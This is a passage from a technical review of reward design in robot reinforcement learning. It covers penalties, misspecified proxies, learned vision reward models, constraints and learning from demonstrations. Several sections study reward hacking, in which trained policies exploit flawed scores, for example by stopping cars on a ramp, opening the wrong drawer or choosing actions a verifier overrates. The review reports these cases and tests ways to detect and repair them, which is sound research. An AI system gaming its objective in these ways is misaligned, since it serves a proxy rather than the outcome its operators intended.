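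To test this, they capped the squared velocity at 4 before multiplying it by β. With β = 1, one pendulum stayed up for 0.02 seconds without the cap and 5.7 seconds with it, compared with 6.9 seconds with no velocity penalty. For the arm, the time rose from 0.01 to 9.5 seconds. On the pendulum's training data, the cap reduced the critic's squared error by a factor of about 25,000. These figures come from one seed, but the cap also prevented the collapse when results were averaged over five seeds.

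For the pendulum, the cap may also have changed which behaviour earns the most reward. Hanging motionless earns −11 per step, or about −1,100 in discounted total. If the squared joint speeds add up to 100, as when one joint alone turns at 10 rad/s, the uncapped penalty is 100 per step. Eleven such steps add up to about the same penalty as hanging motionless indefinitely, so without the cap, staying down may be close to the best policy. With the cap, the penalty never exceeds 4 per step, and swinging up is clearly better.

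The learning explanation looks stronger for the arm. If it stays half a metre from its target, it loses 1.7 per step from the position error alone, or about 166 in total after discounting. The penalty for moving at a joint speed of 1 rad/s for a few dozen steps is much smaller. Reaching the target should therefore give a higher return even without the cap, which suggests that a better policy existed and PPO failed to find it.

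Control penalties can slow learning even when they are far too small to prevent it. In single runs by Fabisch and colleagues, the re-entry controller usually needed 250,000 to 600,000 training steps before it could follow a whole trajectory. Raising the penalty weight on flap movements from 0.05 to 0.2 increased this to about a million steps, and raising it to 0.5 increased it to 2.2 million.

In *Trajectory First*, Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025) deliberately produced a similar failure by greatly increasing the penalties for collisions. A simulated robot arm had to press a button inside a box. It earned reward for moving close to the button and pressing it, and a penalty for forceful contact with the rest of the box. With the increased penalties, an existing method that learns several different policies at once produced policies that avoided the button altogether and earned returns near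 zero.

They then kept the raised penalties but changed how training began. An evolutionary search first found whole arm movements that scored well, and the learner started from those examples. All the policies trained this way pressed the button. Their returns were also lower than under the original penalties, but much higher than those of the policies that touched nothing.

Ng's comparison scores a better behaviour with the same reward. Here, pressing the button earned more than avoiding it even under the raised penalties, so the reward still ranked these two behaviours correctly. The original learner had failed to find the better one because its early attempts to reach the button mostly ended in collisions. A designer who saw only the arm staying away from the box could easily have blamed the penalty weights alone.

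## Experiments that optimise a flawed reward harder

A stronger learner might have helped the arm that avoided the button. But when a reward ranks a worse behaviour above a better one, a stronger learner can do harm because it is more likely to find the worse one. Researchers measure this effect by keeping an imperfect reward fixed and varying how hard the learner optimises it.

### Larger networks and longer training

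In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the first systematic study of this kind. They used four simulations: automated cars in highway traffic, social-distancing rules during an epidemic, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies along a river and shoots enemies. They wrote nine proxy rewards for these simulations, trained policies on each, and scored the policies on a separate true reward.

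Four of the proxies are misweighted, for example by penalising lane changes too little. Another four have what Pan and colleagues call ontological errors, meaning they use different quantities to capture the same concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time. The last has the wrong scope, because it measures speed only near the point where cars merge.

They measured capability mainly by the number of parameters in the networks, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000. As the networks grew, the true reward fell under five of the nine proxies (one misweighted, three ontological and the one with the wrong scope), and under four of those it fell suddenly. This suggests that measuring the wrong quantity is more dangerous than weighting the right ones badly, but nine proxies are too few to settle it, and a larger error in the weights might have done more damage.

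Pan and colleagues also varied capability in other ways. In Riverraid, they trained for longer on a proxy that underweighted smooth movement. The true reward rose with the proxy at first, then fell, although larger networks had not lowered it under the same proxy. Finer control over the cars' acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same. More infection testing, which gives the epidemic policy better observations, lowered the true reward slightly, with no clear change in the proxy. Neither of the last two results is reward hacking in the strict sense, because the policies did not score higher on the proxy.

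Greater capability sometimes improved the true reward as well as the proxy. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks did better on both, because a plane that survives longer earns points for passing more checkpoints. Some agents, however, found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level, where it survives without shooting.

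Whether harder optimisation makes the outcome worse also depends on what the experimenters choose as the true reward. For the insulin policy, the proxy was the patient's medical risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment, at $1,350 per emergency visit and $0.32 per unit of insulin. Larger networks reduced the risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more. A patient with good insurance might well prefer the larger network because it lowers their medical risk.

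### Cars that stop on the ramp

The case of the traffic controller that blocks the on-ramp to raise average speed is not ambiguous in this way. The policy observes the position and speed of each automated car and of the cars directly ahead and behind, then sets the automated cars' acceleration. A standard model of human driving controls all the other cars. The true reward favours short commutes and gentle acceleration.

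Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Only networks above a certain size learned to stop the automated cars on the ramp.

Suppose there are 18 cars on the highway and two automated cars on the ramp. If the two cars merge, all 20 drive at 22 m/s. If they stop, the other 18 drive at 25 m/s and the average speed of all 20 is 22.5 m/s, so stopping earns the higher proxy reward. Over 1.1 km, stopping shortens the trip for the 18 cars from 50 to 44 seconds. But if the two stopped cars wait for ten minutes, the average trip for all 20 takes 100 seconds instead of 50.

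Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change of behaviour a phase transition. The change may be sudden in this case because a car that creeps along the ramp and merges late is slow itself and also slows the highway, so a policy halfway between merging and stopping probably earns less than either. An engineer who extrapolated from the smaller networks would not have predicted the change.

Average speed correlated negatively with the true reward, so a simple correlation check would be enough to identify it as a poor proxy. Most of the other proxies that led to hacking correlated positively with the true reward, both early in training and at the end. A positive correlation therefore does not prevent reward hacking by itself, which is consistent with later formal work on correlated proxies.

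Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a small network that people had judged acceptable. They scored three detectors by how often each rated a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one, so guessing would give 50%. With average speed as the proxy, the detectors scored 53%, 55% and 71%. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks.

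*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two later studies that found similar declines with other optimisers. Gao and colleagues (2023) had a language model write several answers and kept the one a reward model scored highest. As the number of answers grew, the true quality of the chosen one rose and then fell. Bakshi and Bose (2026) let a planner search for actions under a reward learned from human preferences, and the true return fell by up to 76%.

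Pan and colleagues looked for drops in the true reward. More recent robot experiments show that a harmful behaviour can also spread while the success rate rises. In those experiments, neural networks compute the rewards from camera footage of the robot.

### Reward models that watch the robot

A simulator can check whether a mug is in the sink, but a real robot usually has no sensor for that. A person can watch and score every attempt, but this is slow. Several teams have instead adapted vision-language models to do the scoring. These networks are trained on large collections of images and text and can answer questions about a video.

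In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained such a model to score a video of a whole episode against an instruction, from 1 (no progress) to 5 (every requirement met). Most public robot videos show successes, so the team had to manufacture failures. They changed the instructions for some videos, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot had failed because the new instruction was to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short. Together with real attempts that people had scored, this gave about 45,000 training examples. Without the manufactured failures, the average error of the smaller of their two models rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

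Lee and colleagues then used the larger model, RoboReward-8B, as the reward for a real robot arm on two tasks. The table gives success rates over 20 trials each.

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model | 10% | 45% |

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many failures. The model estimates the progress made so far and the probability that the task is complete, and, when given two videos, predicts which one does the task better. It learns to estimate progress from successful demonstrations, where a frame halfway through counts as 50%. Failed attempts can't be labelled this way, but they can serve as the worse video in a comparison. The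 team also played videos backwards to show progress being undone.

On a real robot arm, training with Robometer raised success on one task from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, compared with 55% for RoboReward. Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to RoboReward often giving its top score when the arm picked up the wrong object. The high score ended the episode early and reinforced the mistake.

### The wrong drawer

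Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *CriticHack* that Robometer makes the same kind of mistake. Their simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm, and the drawer above it started partly open. They counted a wrong-object failure if the robot failed the task and pulled the upper drawer out more than 20 mm further. They determined the outcome from the simulator's record of the drawers' positions, but gave Robometer and RoboReward only camera images.

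The robot's controller was a diffusion policy, which generates short sequences of movements by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. After learning from demonstrations, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts, and another 14.1% were wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues trained it further with PPO for 5,040 episodes, using Robometer's estimate of the probability of success at the end of each episode as the reward.

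Averaged over five training runs, success rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures rose by 10.9. As a control, the team repeated the training using the simulator's own measure of how far the middle drawer had opened as the reward. Success then rose by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by 1.6, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The starting policy, the optimiser and the amount of training were the same, so the difference came from the reward. RoboReward-8B gave a similar result to Robometer, with success up 5.9 points and wrong-object failures up 11.6.

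The team then ran the policies on a real Franka arm without further training, with 120 trials for each condition.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The trials with Robometer and with true completion each cover three training runs. The rise in wrong-object failures under Robometer is well outside the margin of error, but the rise in success is not.

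Whether the policy got worse overall depends on how bad it is to open the wrong drawer. Suppose a success scores 1, a wrong-object failure scores −c, and any other failure scores 0. Training with Robometer then did net harm if c is above 0.94 in simulation, or above about 0.42 on the real arm. Opening the wrong drawer hardly matters when a robot is fetching a spoon, but in a pharmacy it could be much worse than doing nothing.

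Two common checks would have missed the problem. The success rate rose, and Robometer looked accurate overall, scoring a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But 83% of the failures were attempts that achieved little, and Robometer scored successes above those 91% of the time. It scored successes above wrong-object failures only 54% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%.

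### Which outcomes training makes more common

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a known formula. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's behaviour has moved from the initial policy's. The probability of each possible execution under the best policy is then proportional to its probability under the initial policy times exp(r/β), where r is the execution's reward.

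The drawer task shows this effect. The starting shares and the first two average scores in the table were measured, and the third average follows from Robometer's overall average of 0.32. The example keeps the arithmetic simple by giving every execution with the same outcome the same score and setting β to 0.5.

| Outcome | Share before | Robometer score | Multiplier | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
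| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 3.6 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14% | 0.61 | 3.4 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 1.4 | 47% |

The average multiplier is 2.1, so any outcome with a larger multiplier becomes more common. Wrong-object failures become more common even though they score slightly below successes, because they replace attempts that score far lower. After training, Luo and colleagues measured shares of 27%, 25% and 48%. The close match is partly luck, since the choice of β was arbitrary and PPO can create behaviour that the initial policy never showed.

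Individual attempts support this account. In a second set of runs, which started from a different policy, 302 failures of other kinds turned into successes and 189 turned into wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes turned into wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures turned into successes.

When optimisation is much stronger, low-scoring attempts almost disappear and the result depends on which outcomes get the highest scores. Luo and colleagues tested this by freezing the diffusion policy and training only the choice of which of 24 fixed noise sequences it starts from. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4. With true completion as the reward, the same method reached 54 successes. Pan and colleagues observed the same decline in successes, and the formula covers both this decline and the case where success and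 failure rise together.

### A prediction and a repair

The formula needs only attempts by the initial policy, so the team could make predictions before training. They chose a second task, in which the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. The initial policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the decoy took the place of stacking the target. The team therefore needed to compare the score for stacking the decoy with the score for stacking the target, rather than with the average score of all attempts.

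Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from the second of two positions, whichever cube it was. When the target was in the first position and a decoy of nearly the same red was in the second, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and target stacks 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted that training would increase decoy stacks in this arrangement. They predicted no increase if the cubes were swapped or if training mixed the near-red decoy with a blue decoy.

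All three predictions held. Decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the arrangement flagged beforehand and fell from 18% to zero in the other two, where success reached 88% and 84%. A designer who had tested only the swapped arrangement would have concluded that Robometer was a good reward for this task.

The team's repair removes the reward for moving the wrong object. After each simulated episode, the program copies the final scene, returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, and re-renders the camera images. Robometer then scores the new images. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer now looks as if nothing happened, and the average score of wrong-object failures drops from 0.61 to 0.19.

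With this reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points, about the same as with true completion. On the real arm, wrong-object failures were 10.8%. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, wrong-object failures disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. Redrawing the images without moving anything back did not help, so new images alone do not explain why the repair worked.

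A simpler rule, giving zero reward whenever another object moves, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts often nudge the other drawers. The repair avoids this by ignoring all changes to other objects, so a robot that opens the right drawer but knocks over a glass on the way would still get full reward. The repair also needs a simulator in which the program can move objects back.

### Choosing the best of 75 actions

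A policy can exploit a flawed score without training. In best-of-N selection, the robot's policy proposes N short sequences of actions, a verifier scores each sequence, and the robot carries out the one with the highest score. Raising N strengthens the search without changing the policy.

Khattar and colleagues tested this on 60 simulated manipulation tasks with safety rules, such as not touching a person's hand. Their verifier simulated each proposal for five control steps and scored it for safety and progress. They then introduced errors into this simulation by adding noise of about 10 cm to the predicted positions of objects or by making the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly.

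Averaged over all tasks and verifier errors, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 still raised the rate of safe task completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for an error-free verifier. The flawed verifiers missed most of the possible gain in safety, reducing rule violations from 10.3% to 9.1%, while the error-free verifier reduced them to 4.5%.

The extra search made results worse on some tasks. In one group involving human safety, with a simulated arm that responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues picked out this group after seeing the results, so it shows that such harm can happen but not how often. The average predicted score also fell, so the drop in safe completion may not be due to reward hacking. Placing a frying pan is a clearer example of reward hacking. Between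 N = 5 and N = 75, the predicted score of the chosen actions rose from 0.12 to 0.20, while their score in the accurate simulation fell from just above zero to just below it.

The candidate with the highest score also tends to be the one the verifier overrates most. If all the candidates are equally good and the verifier's errors are normally distributed, the top candidate is overrated by about 1.2 standard deviations on average when there are 5 candidates and by about 2.4 when there are 75. Discarding every action that the verifier predicts to be unsafe does not solve this. When Khattar and colleagues applied that rule to saved decisions with noisy object positions, the number of unsafe actions that passed as safe and were selected rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75.

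Another experiment selected among the candidates at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen. For the arm that responded too strongly, the best setting raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2%. With noisy object positions, the gain was only about one percentage point, and no single setting worked best for every kind of error.

### Better reward models, early stopping and staying close

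These experiments may show only that the reward models were not yet good enough. There is good evidence that accuracy matters. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out episodes and the success of policies trained with it. Human scores also gave better results than RoboReward on both of their real-world tasks.

But a reward that a learner optimises needs more than a low average error, as the gripper hovering in front of the camera showed. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out that occasional errors matter less when a model filters recordings made without access to its scores, because the errors average out. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real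 robots and reached a similar conclusion. The best models' final scores were good enough for choosing between whole attempts, but their moment-by-moment scores tracked how much of the attempt had elapsed more closely than progress on the task.

In the drawer task, a reward model that scores the relevant failures more accurately does solve the problem. Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 attempts that the simulator had labelled as successes or failures. The classifier gave wrong-object failures low scores, and using it as the reward raised success by 15.8 points without increasing those failures. Its training data included attempts by policies that had learned the wrong behaviour from earlier rewards, which general-purpose models are not normally trained on.

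Early stopping works if the proxy and the true reward rise together for a while and then separate, as they did in Riverraid, but the designer needs some measure of the true reward to know when to stop. On the drawer task there was no safe period, because success and wrong-object failures had both risen by the first checkpoint. Success was still up at the end of training, so it remained a poor warning sign.

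Keeping the policy close to its starting point has a similar limit. In the drawer example, raising β from 0.5 to 2 lowers success from 30% to 20% and wrong-object failures from 23% to 16%. At both settings, each point of success gained in training comes with about 0.7 points of extra wrong-object failures. The penalty controls how far the policy moves but hardly affects the direction. Luo and colleagues similarly found that wrong-object failures grew steadily with distance from the initial policy, and that policies trained on harmless rewards had moved about as far.

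This is consistent with the earlier theorem that a penalty on unfamiliar states can guarantee an improvement. The guarantee concerns the average intended reward, and the drawer policies did improve if that reward counts only successes. A penalty is most useful against behaviour that the initial policy almost never shows, such as stopping on a ramp forever, but here the initial policy already opened the wrong drawer in one attempt out of seven.

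Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) object in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* that staying close also limits legitimate improvement. Their alternative screens each new experience before the learner uses it. It briefly trains one copy of the policy with the experience and one without it, compares them using the rewards and values learned so far, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score.

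In four grid worlds and three simulated robots, this method did about as well as training on the true reward. One robot, an arm, could earn a false bonus of 50 by holding its tip in a small hidden region. The method needs initial data without reward hacking. For the robots, random movements provided this data because they almost never triggered the bonuses. On the drawer task, the initial data would contain wrong-object failures with high scores, so the screening would probably let them through.

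Wan and colleagues suggest scoring the trained policy with several other reward models not used in its training. This exposes errors that only one model makes, but RoboReward-8B gave wrong-object failures and successes the same average score, 0.95, so scoring with it would not have revealed Robometer's mistake. Luo and colleagues use a more direct check. Someone labels 120 to 512 attempts by the initial policy, and the designer compares the reward model's average score for each kind of failure with the scores of the attempts that failure could replace. In all nine of their studies, this correctly predicted whether training would increase wrong-object failures, and they made seven of these predictions before training. The check covers only the kinds of failure that the initial policy already produces and that the person thought to label.

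## Experiments with constraints, demonstrations and language models

When designers find a fault in a reward, they usually change some penalty weights by hand and train again. To avoid this, researchers have tried stating limits in physical units and letting the training program find the weights, inferring the objective from a skilled operator's demonstrations, and having a language model write and revise the reward.

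### A limit in place of a weight

A drone's owner may not care how much energy a trip uses as long as it stays within a budget. A weighted penalty expresses this badly, because it goes on rewarding savings when there is energy to spare. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, use the standard alternative, a constrained Markov decision process. Each limited quantity has its own cost function, and the program looks for the policy π that maximises

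J(π) subject to Jₖ(π) ≤ dₖ for every k,

where J is the expected return, Jₖ is the expected discounted sum of the k-th cost, and dₖ is its limit.

The classical solution turns the limit back into a penalty. With a single cost c and limit d, let

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

For a fixed λ, the term λd is a constant, so the policy that maximises L also maximises the expected discounted sum of r − λc. The multiplier λ is therefore an ordinary penalty weight, but the training program sets it. The program raises λ when the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it when the policy stays below:

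λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)), where η is a step size.

The delivery drone from the earlier example can make its trip in 5 minutes using 14 watt-hours, in 8 minutes using 10, or in 12 minutes using 4. It may use 10 watt-hours per trip on average. Suppose λ starts at zero and, after each trip, rises by 0.1 minutes per watt-hour for each watt-hour over the limit or falls by the same amount for each watt-hour under it. The drone picks the trip with the lowest total of time plus λ times energy. At first this is the fastest trip, which exceeds the limit by 4 watt-hours, so λ rises to 0.4 and then 0.8. Now the slowest trip has the lowest total, at 12 + 0.8·4 = 15.2. It uses 6 watt-hours less than the limit, so λ drops to 0.2. λ then cycles through 0.6, 1.0, 0.4, 0.8 and back to 0.2. In each cycle, the drone makes three fast trips and two slow ones, which average 10 watt-hours and 7.8 minutes.

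The multiplier in this example never settles. A neural network changes more gradually, but Kim and colleagues say multiplier methods are often unstable and sensitive to their settings.

The drone also never makes the 8-minute trip, because alternating between the other two is 12 seconds faster on average. No fixed weight would make the 8-minute trip best either, since λ would have to be above 0.75 to beat the fast trip and below 0.67 to beat the slow one. If the battery holds only 12 watt-hours, three in five trips end with an empty battery even though the drone meets its average limit.

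Kim and colleagues therefore use two kinds of limit. A walking robot can't avoid all slipping on wet ground, so they limit the average speed of its feet while they touch the ground. For events that should not happen, such as the body hitting the ground, the cost is 1 at every time step where the event occurs and 0 otherwise, so the average cost is the probability of the event. A policy that acts partly at random can hardly meet a limit of zero, so they allow 2.5%. At their 100 decisions per second, that still permits the event in two or three time steps every second on average. A limit that must never be broken needs a separate check while the machine runs, like the one on the satellite in the next section.

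### Three reward terms and eleven limits

Kim and colleagues add log(d − J_c)/t to the objective for each limit d on a cost J_c, instead of using multipliers. The slope of this term with respect to J_c is −1/(t(d − J_c)), so its size acts as a penalty weight that grows as the policy approaches the limit. At their setting of t = 100, the weight is 0.1 when the margin is 0.1, and 10 when the margin is 0.001. The logarithm is undefined for a policy that is already over the limit, as an untrained one usually is. The method therefore relaxes each broken limit to just above the current cost and tightens it as the policy improves.

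"Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints" trains legged robots with a reward that has only three terms, for following the commanded velocity, using little torque and moving smoothly. Eleven constraints cover the rest, including joint angles, body contact, gait timing and foot clearance. The paper compares this with a 12-term reward that the same team had carefully tuned for a four-legged robot called Raibo. The constrained version has 14 terms, so it doesn't shorten the specification. Its advantage is that many of the numbers have physical units, and some come straight from the file that describes the robot.

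The constrained specification carried over to other robots better than the 12-term reward did. Kim and colleagues used constraints to train seven robots in simulation, from an 11 kg quadruped to the 135 kg humanoid Atlas. They changed only the torque weight in the reward, but also adapted some limits to each robot's size and shape. They then applied both specifications, as tuned for Raibo, to ANYmal C, which is twice as heavy. The constrained policy still followed commands about as well. The policy trained with the 12-term reward followed them poorly and moved its hips far from their normal position, because the posture penalty was now too small relative to the other terms.

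The team also ran constrained policies on two real robots. Raibo ran at 2 m/s on grass and climbed slippery slopes of about 32° at 1 m/s. In 25 minutes of outdoor recordings, its joint angles, joint speeds and torques exceeded their limits 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.2% of the time, all below the permitted 2.5%.

In one small exercise, constraints took less tuning than penalties. A simulated robot trained only to move forward with little effort hit the ground with its shanks, slipped and ignored the desired gait. Fixing this with penalties took nine rounds of training, in which the weight on body contact went from 1 to 100 to 10,000, and the last gait penalty made slipping slightly worse again. Fixing it with constraints took three rounds, one for each limit. The exact ratio means little, because this is a single scenario from the paper that introduced the constrained method.

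Kim and colleagues still had to tune the reward and set some limits by judgement when they used constraints. On Raibo, the constrained version had a velocity error of 0.50, against 0.36 for the 12-term reward. They traced the gap to their quadratic tracking penalty. Replacing it with an exponential kernel reduced the error to 0.37, but they had to retune the weights and the robot used more torque. They chose Atlas's hip range by watching videos of the robot walking, and used training logs to set the limit on how fast the body may bounce, roll and pitch.

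### Losing future rewards

*CaT*, short for "constraints as terminations" (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024), enforces limits through early termination of episodes, which most training programs already support. When the robot breaks a limit, the program multiplies current and future rewards by 1 − δ, as if the episode had ended with probability δ, but the simulation continues. The program calculates a δ for each limit, proportional to the size of the violation relative to the largest recent violations, and uses the largest δ.

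Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per step with a discount factor of 0.99, for a return of 100. A single violation with δ = 0.25 reduces its return by 25. If it breaks a limit at every step with δ = 0.05, its return falls to about 16. The method requires positive rewards, because a robot expecting negative rewards would benefit from losing them. The penalty also depends on expected future reward, so a robot that expects little has little incentive to respect the limits. And because only the largest δ applies, a robot that is badly breaking one limit can break others slightly without further penalty.

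Chane-Sane and colleagues used more than 60 constraint terms, many of them one per joint or foot, and a reward that covered only velocity tracking. Earlier rewards for such robots had about a dozen terms. For most limits, the maximum δ rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. It was 1 from the start only for collisions and hard footfalls. When the researchers set it to 1 for every limit, the robot learned nothing, because an untrained robot always breaks some limit and so never receives a reward.

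They tested the policies on a real four-legged robot, Solo-12, which had to climb stairs forwards and sideways, walk up a slope and climb a platform as high as its body. Cameras in the room tracked the robot's position, which the team used to work out the terrain around it. The table gives averages over 160 attempts for each version.

| Version | Success | Time above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
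| Velocity tracking as a reward | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| Velocity tracking as a constraint | 90.6% | 1.7% |
| Style limits active on all terrain | 34.4% | 3.7% |

The last row shows how constraints can go wrong. A limit that keeps the body level makes the robot walk neatly on flat ground, but the robot has to tilt to climb. The first two versions switch such style limits off on uneven ground. A strict limit leaves the robot little room to sacrifice neatness for progress, whereas a badly weighted penalty would have allowed some.

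The difference between the first two rows comes mostly from the sideways stairs, where success was 42.5% with tracking as a reward and 85% with tracking as a constraint. With the reward, the robot often did not step onto the stairs, which avoided the limit violations that climbing was likely to cause. When tracking was a constraint, standing still also broke a limit, and the robot climbed more often but exceeded its torque limit more often.

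### Weights from a pilot's flying

Sometimes the designer can't state the limits either, but knows someone who can do the task. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recordings of an expert and searches for a reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal or nearly optimal. The reward is often assumed to be a weighted sum of known features, such as squared position error and squared acceleration, with unknown weights. The return is then the same weighted sum of the feature totals, so a policy whose totals match the expert's gets the same return as the expert, whatever the true weights are.

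The algorithm guesses weights, trains a policy, compares the policy's totals with the expert's, adjusts the weights and repeats. Suppose a person driving the cart accumulates 0.5 in squared position error and 0.3 in squared acceleration, while the policy accumulates 0.3 and 0.9. The policy accelerates too hard, so the algorithm increases the weight on acceleration. Because many sets of weights share the same best controller, the final weights can reproduce the person's driving even if they differ from the person's own, and they may then produce the wrong behaviour on a different cart.

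The Stanford autonomous helicopter was an early test on a real machine. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) used a reward with 24 features: the squares of the tracking errors, their running sums, the control inputs and the changes in those inputs. They recorded a pilot's flights and ran the algorithm, but the reward weights it tried were often unsafe to fly. So they followed its logic by hand, changing the weights of the features on which the controller differed most from the pilot.

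For the flip, the researchers spent about an hour choosing reward weights that worked in simulation. The real helicopter oscillated with these weights, though it did not when the pilot flew flips, so they raised the penalty on changes in the control inputs. Because a flip needs some fast changes, they first planned the input sequence and then penalised only departures from it. The helicopter could then repeat flips and rolls without a pause. It also flew twelve circuits of a steeply banked circle with a typical position error of 1.5 m, an accuracy that expert pilots can keep up for one or two circuits at most.

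### A trajectory that nobody could write down

The 2006 controllers still tracked trajectories that the team had specified by hand. In the tic-toc, the helicopter points its tail at the ground and swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum. Every trajectory the team wrote for this manoeuvre failed, because pitch, thrust and motion in both directions depend on each other in complicated ways. The pilot could fly it, but never perfectly and never the same way twice.

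Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, inferred the trajectory the pilot was trying to fly. They recorded about ten attempts at each manoeuvre and kept roughly the best five. Averaging these flights moment by moment would not work, because if the helicopter is upright after two seconds in one flight and upside down in another, the average matches neither and a helicopter probably could not fly it.

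Their model treats each recording as a noisy copy of one hidden trajectory, played at a varying speed:

yⱼ = z_τ(j) + noise,

where yⱼ is the j-th measurement in a recording, z is the hidden trajectory and τ(j) is the matching moment in it. The hidden trajectory must also approximately obey a model of the helicopter's dynamics. The program alternates between two steps. With the timing fixed, it estimates the hidden trajectory and the noise levels. With the trajectory fixed, it finds the timing that lines up each recording best. Separate terms allow for slow drift in each flight and for errors in the dynamics model that recur in every recording.

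The controller then minimised a quadratic penalty on deviations from the inferred trajectory. It flew the tic-toc on the first attempt. In an airshow of about a dozen manoeuvres, the typical position error was 3.29 m on the first flight and 1.75 m after the team used flight data to improve the dynamics model. The pilot agreed that the controller flew better than he had in his demonstrations.

Abbeel and colleagues found that a fairly wide range of penalty weights worked, probably because the helicopter could fly the inferred trajectory almost exactly. When a system can follow its reference closely, all the tracking errors can be small at once, so their relative weights matter less. The helicopter often could not follow hand-written trajectories as closely. Similarly, the humanoid could not lift its foot until the designer repaired the reference.

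For rolls, the spread in position fell from about 4.6 m with the earlier method to 2.3 m with the new one. The new method used both the inferred trajectory and a more accurate dynamics model for each part of the manoeuvre, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

Pooling several flights removes errors that differ between them, but it cannot distinguish a mistake that the pilot makes every time from what the pilot intended. To guard against this, the team added advice, for example that a flip should stay in one place and a loop should lie in a vertical plane. They therefore still wrote part of the specification by hand, though in terms that a pilot would use to teach a beginner.

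This method infers a trajectory but leaves the weights to the designer, so it isn't strictly inverse reinforcement learning. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) classes it as a form of behavioural cloning, or copying the expert. Later work has relaxed the reference further. *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a drone to fly through aerobatic waypoints that can move during the flight, when recomputing a full trajectory would take too long.

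### Style from motion recordings

The designer of a walking robot may want it to move like a person without copying particular steps. Adversarial motion priors, which come from computer animation, learn this style from recordings of human motion. A second network, the discriminator, receives pieces of motion and estimates the probability D that they come from the recordings rather than from the policy. In addition to its task reward, the policy receives a style reward that rises with D. The two networks train together, so the discriminator improves as the policy does.

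In *Learning to Walk in Costume*, Flores Alvarez, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Cosmo, a 25 kg humanoid built to look like a film character. Its head weighs 4 kg, and its decorative shells restrict its joints and break easily. The style reward is log D, where D is the discriminator's output. This reward is 0 for perfectly convincing motion (D = 1), −0.7 at D = 0.5 and −2.3 at D = 0.1. A reward that is never positive can encourage the robot to fall, so the task terms have to outweigh it.

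Cosmo walked with a human-like swing of the shoulders, but six hand-written terms remained alongside the style reward: two for following the commanded velocity and turning rate, one for smooth joint motion, and three for the height, orientation and impact of the feet. When Flores Alvarez and colleagues removed either the foot-height term or the impact term in simulation, the robot took faster steps and hit the ground with dangerous spikes of force.

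A recording of joint positions shows how a person moves but not how hard their feet land. In *ADP*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead give the discriminator contact forces, momentum and the motion of the centre of mass, taken from examples they compute by trajectory optimisation. Their humanoid withstood pushes 16.7% stronger than one trained with the usual motion prior, at the same 80% success rate, and recovered in about half the time.

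The choice of recordings is also part of the specification. Human walking clips alone were not enough for Cosmo. It almost jumped when it started to walk if the examples lacked a standing pose, and it took rapid, shallow steps if they lacked recordings of a conventional controller walking slowly on the same robot. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) uses 127 clips, all of walking, so that the prior doesn't encourage other movements.

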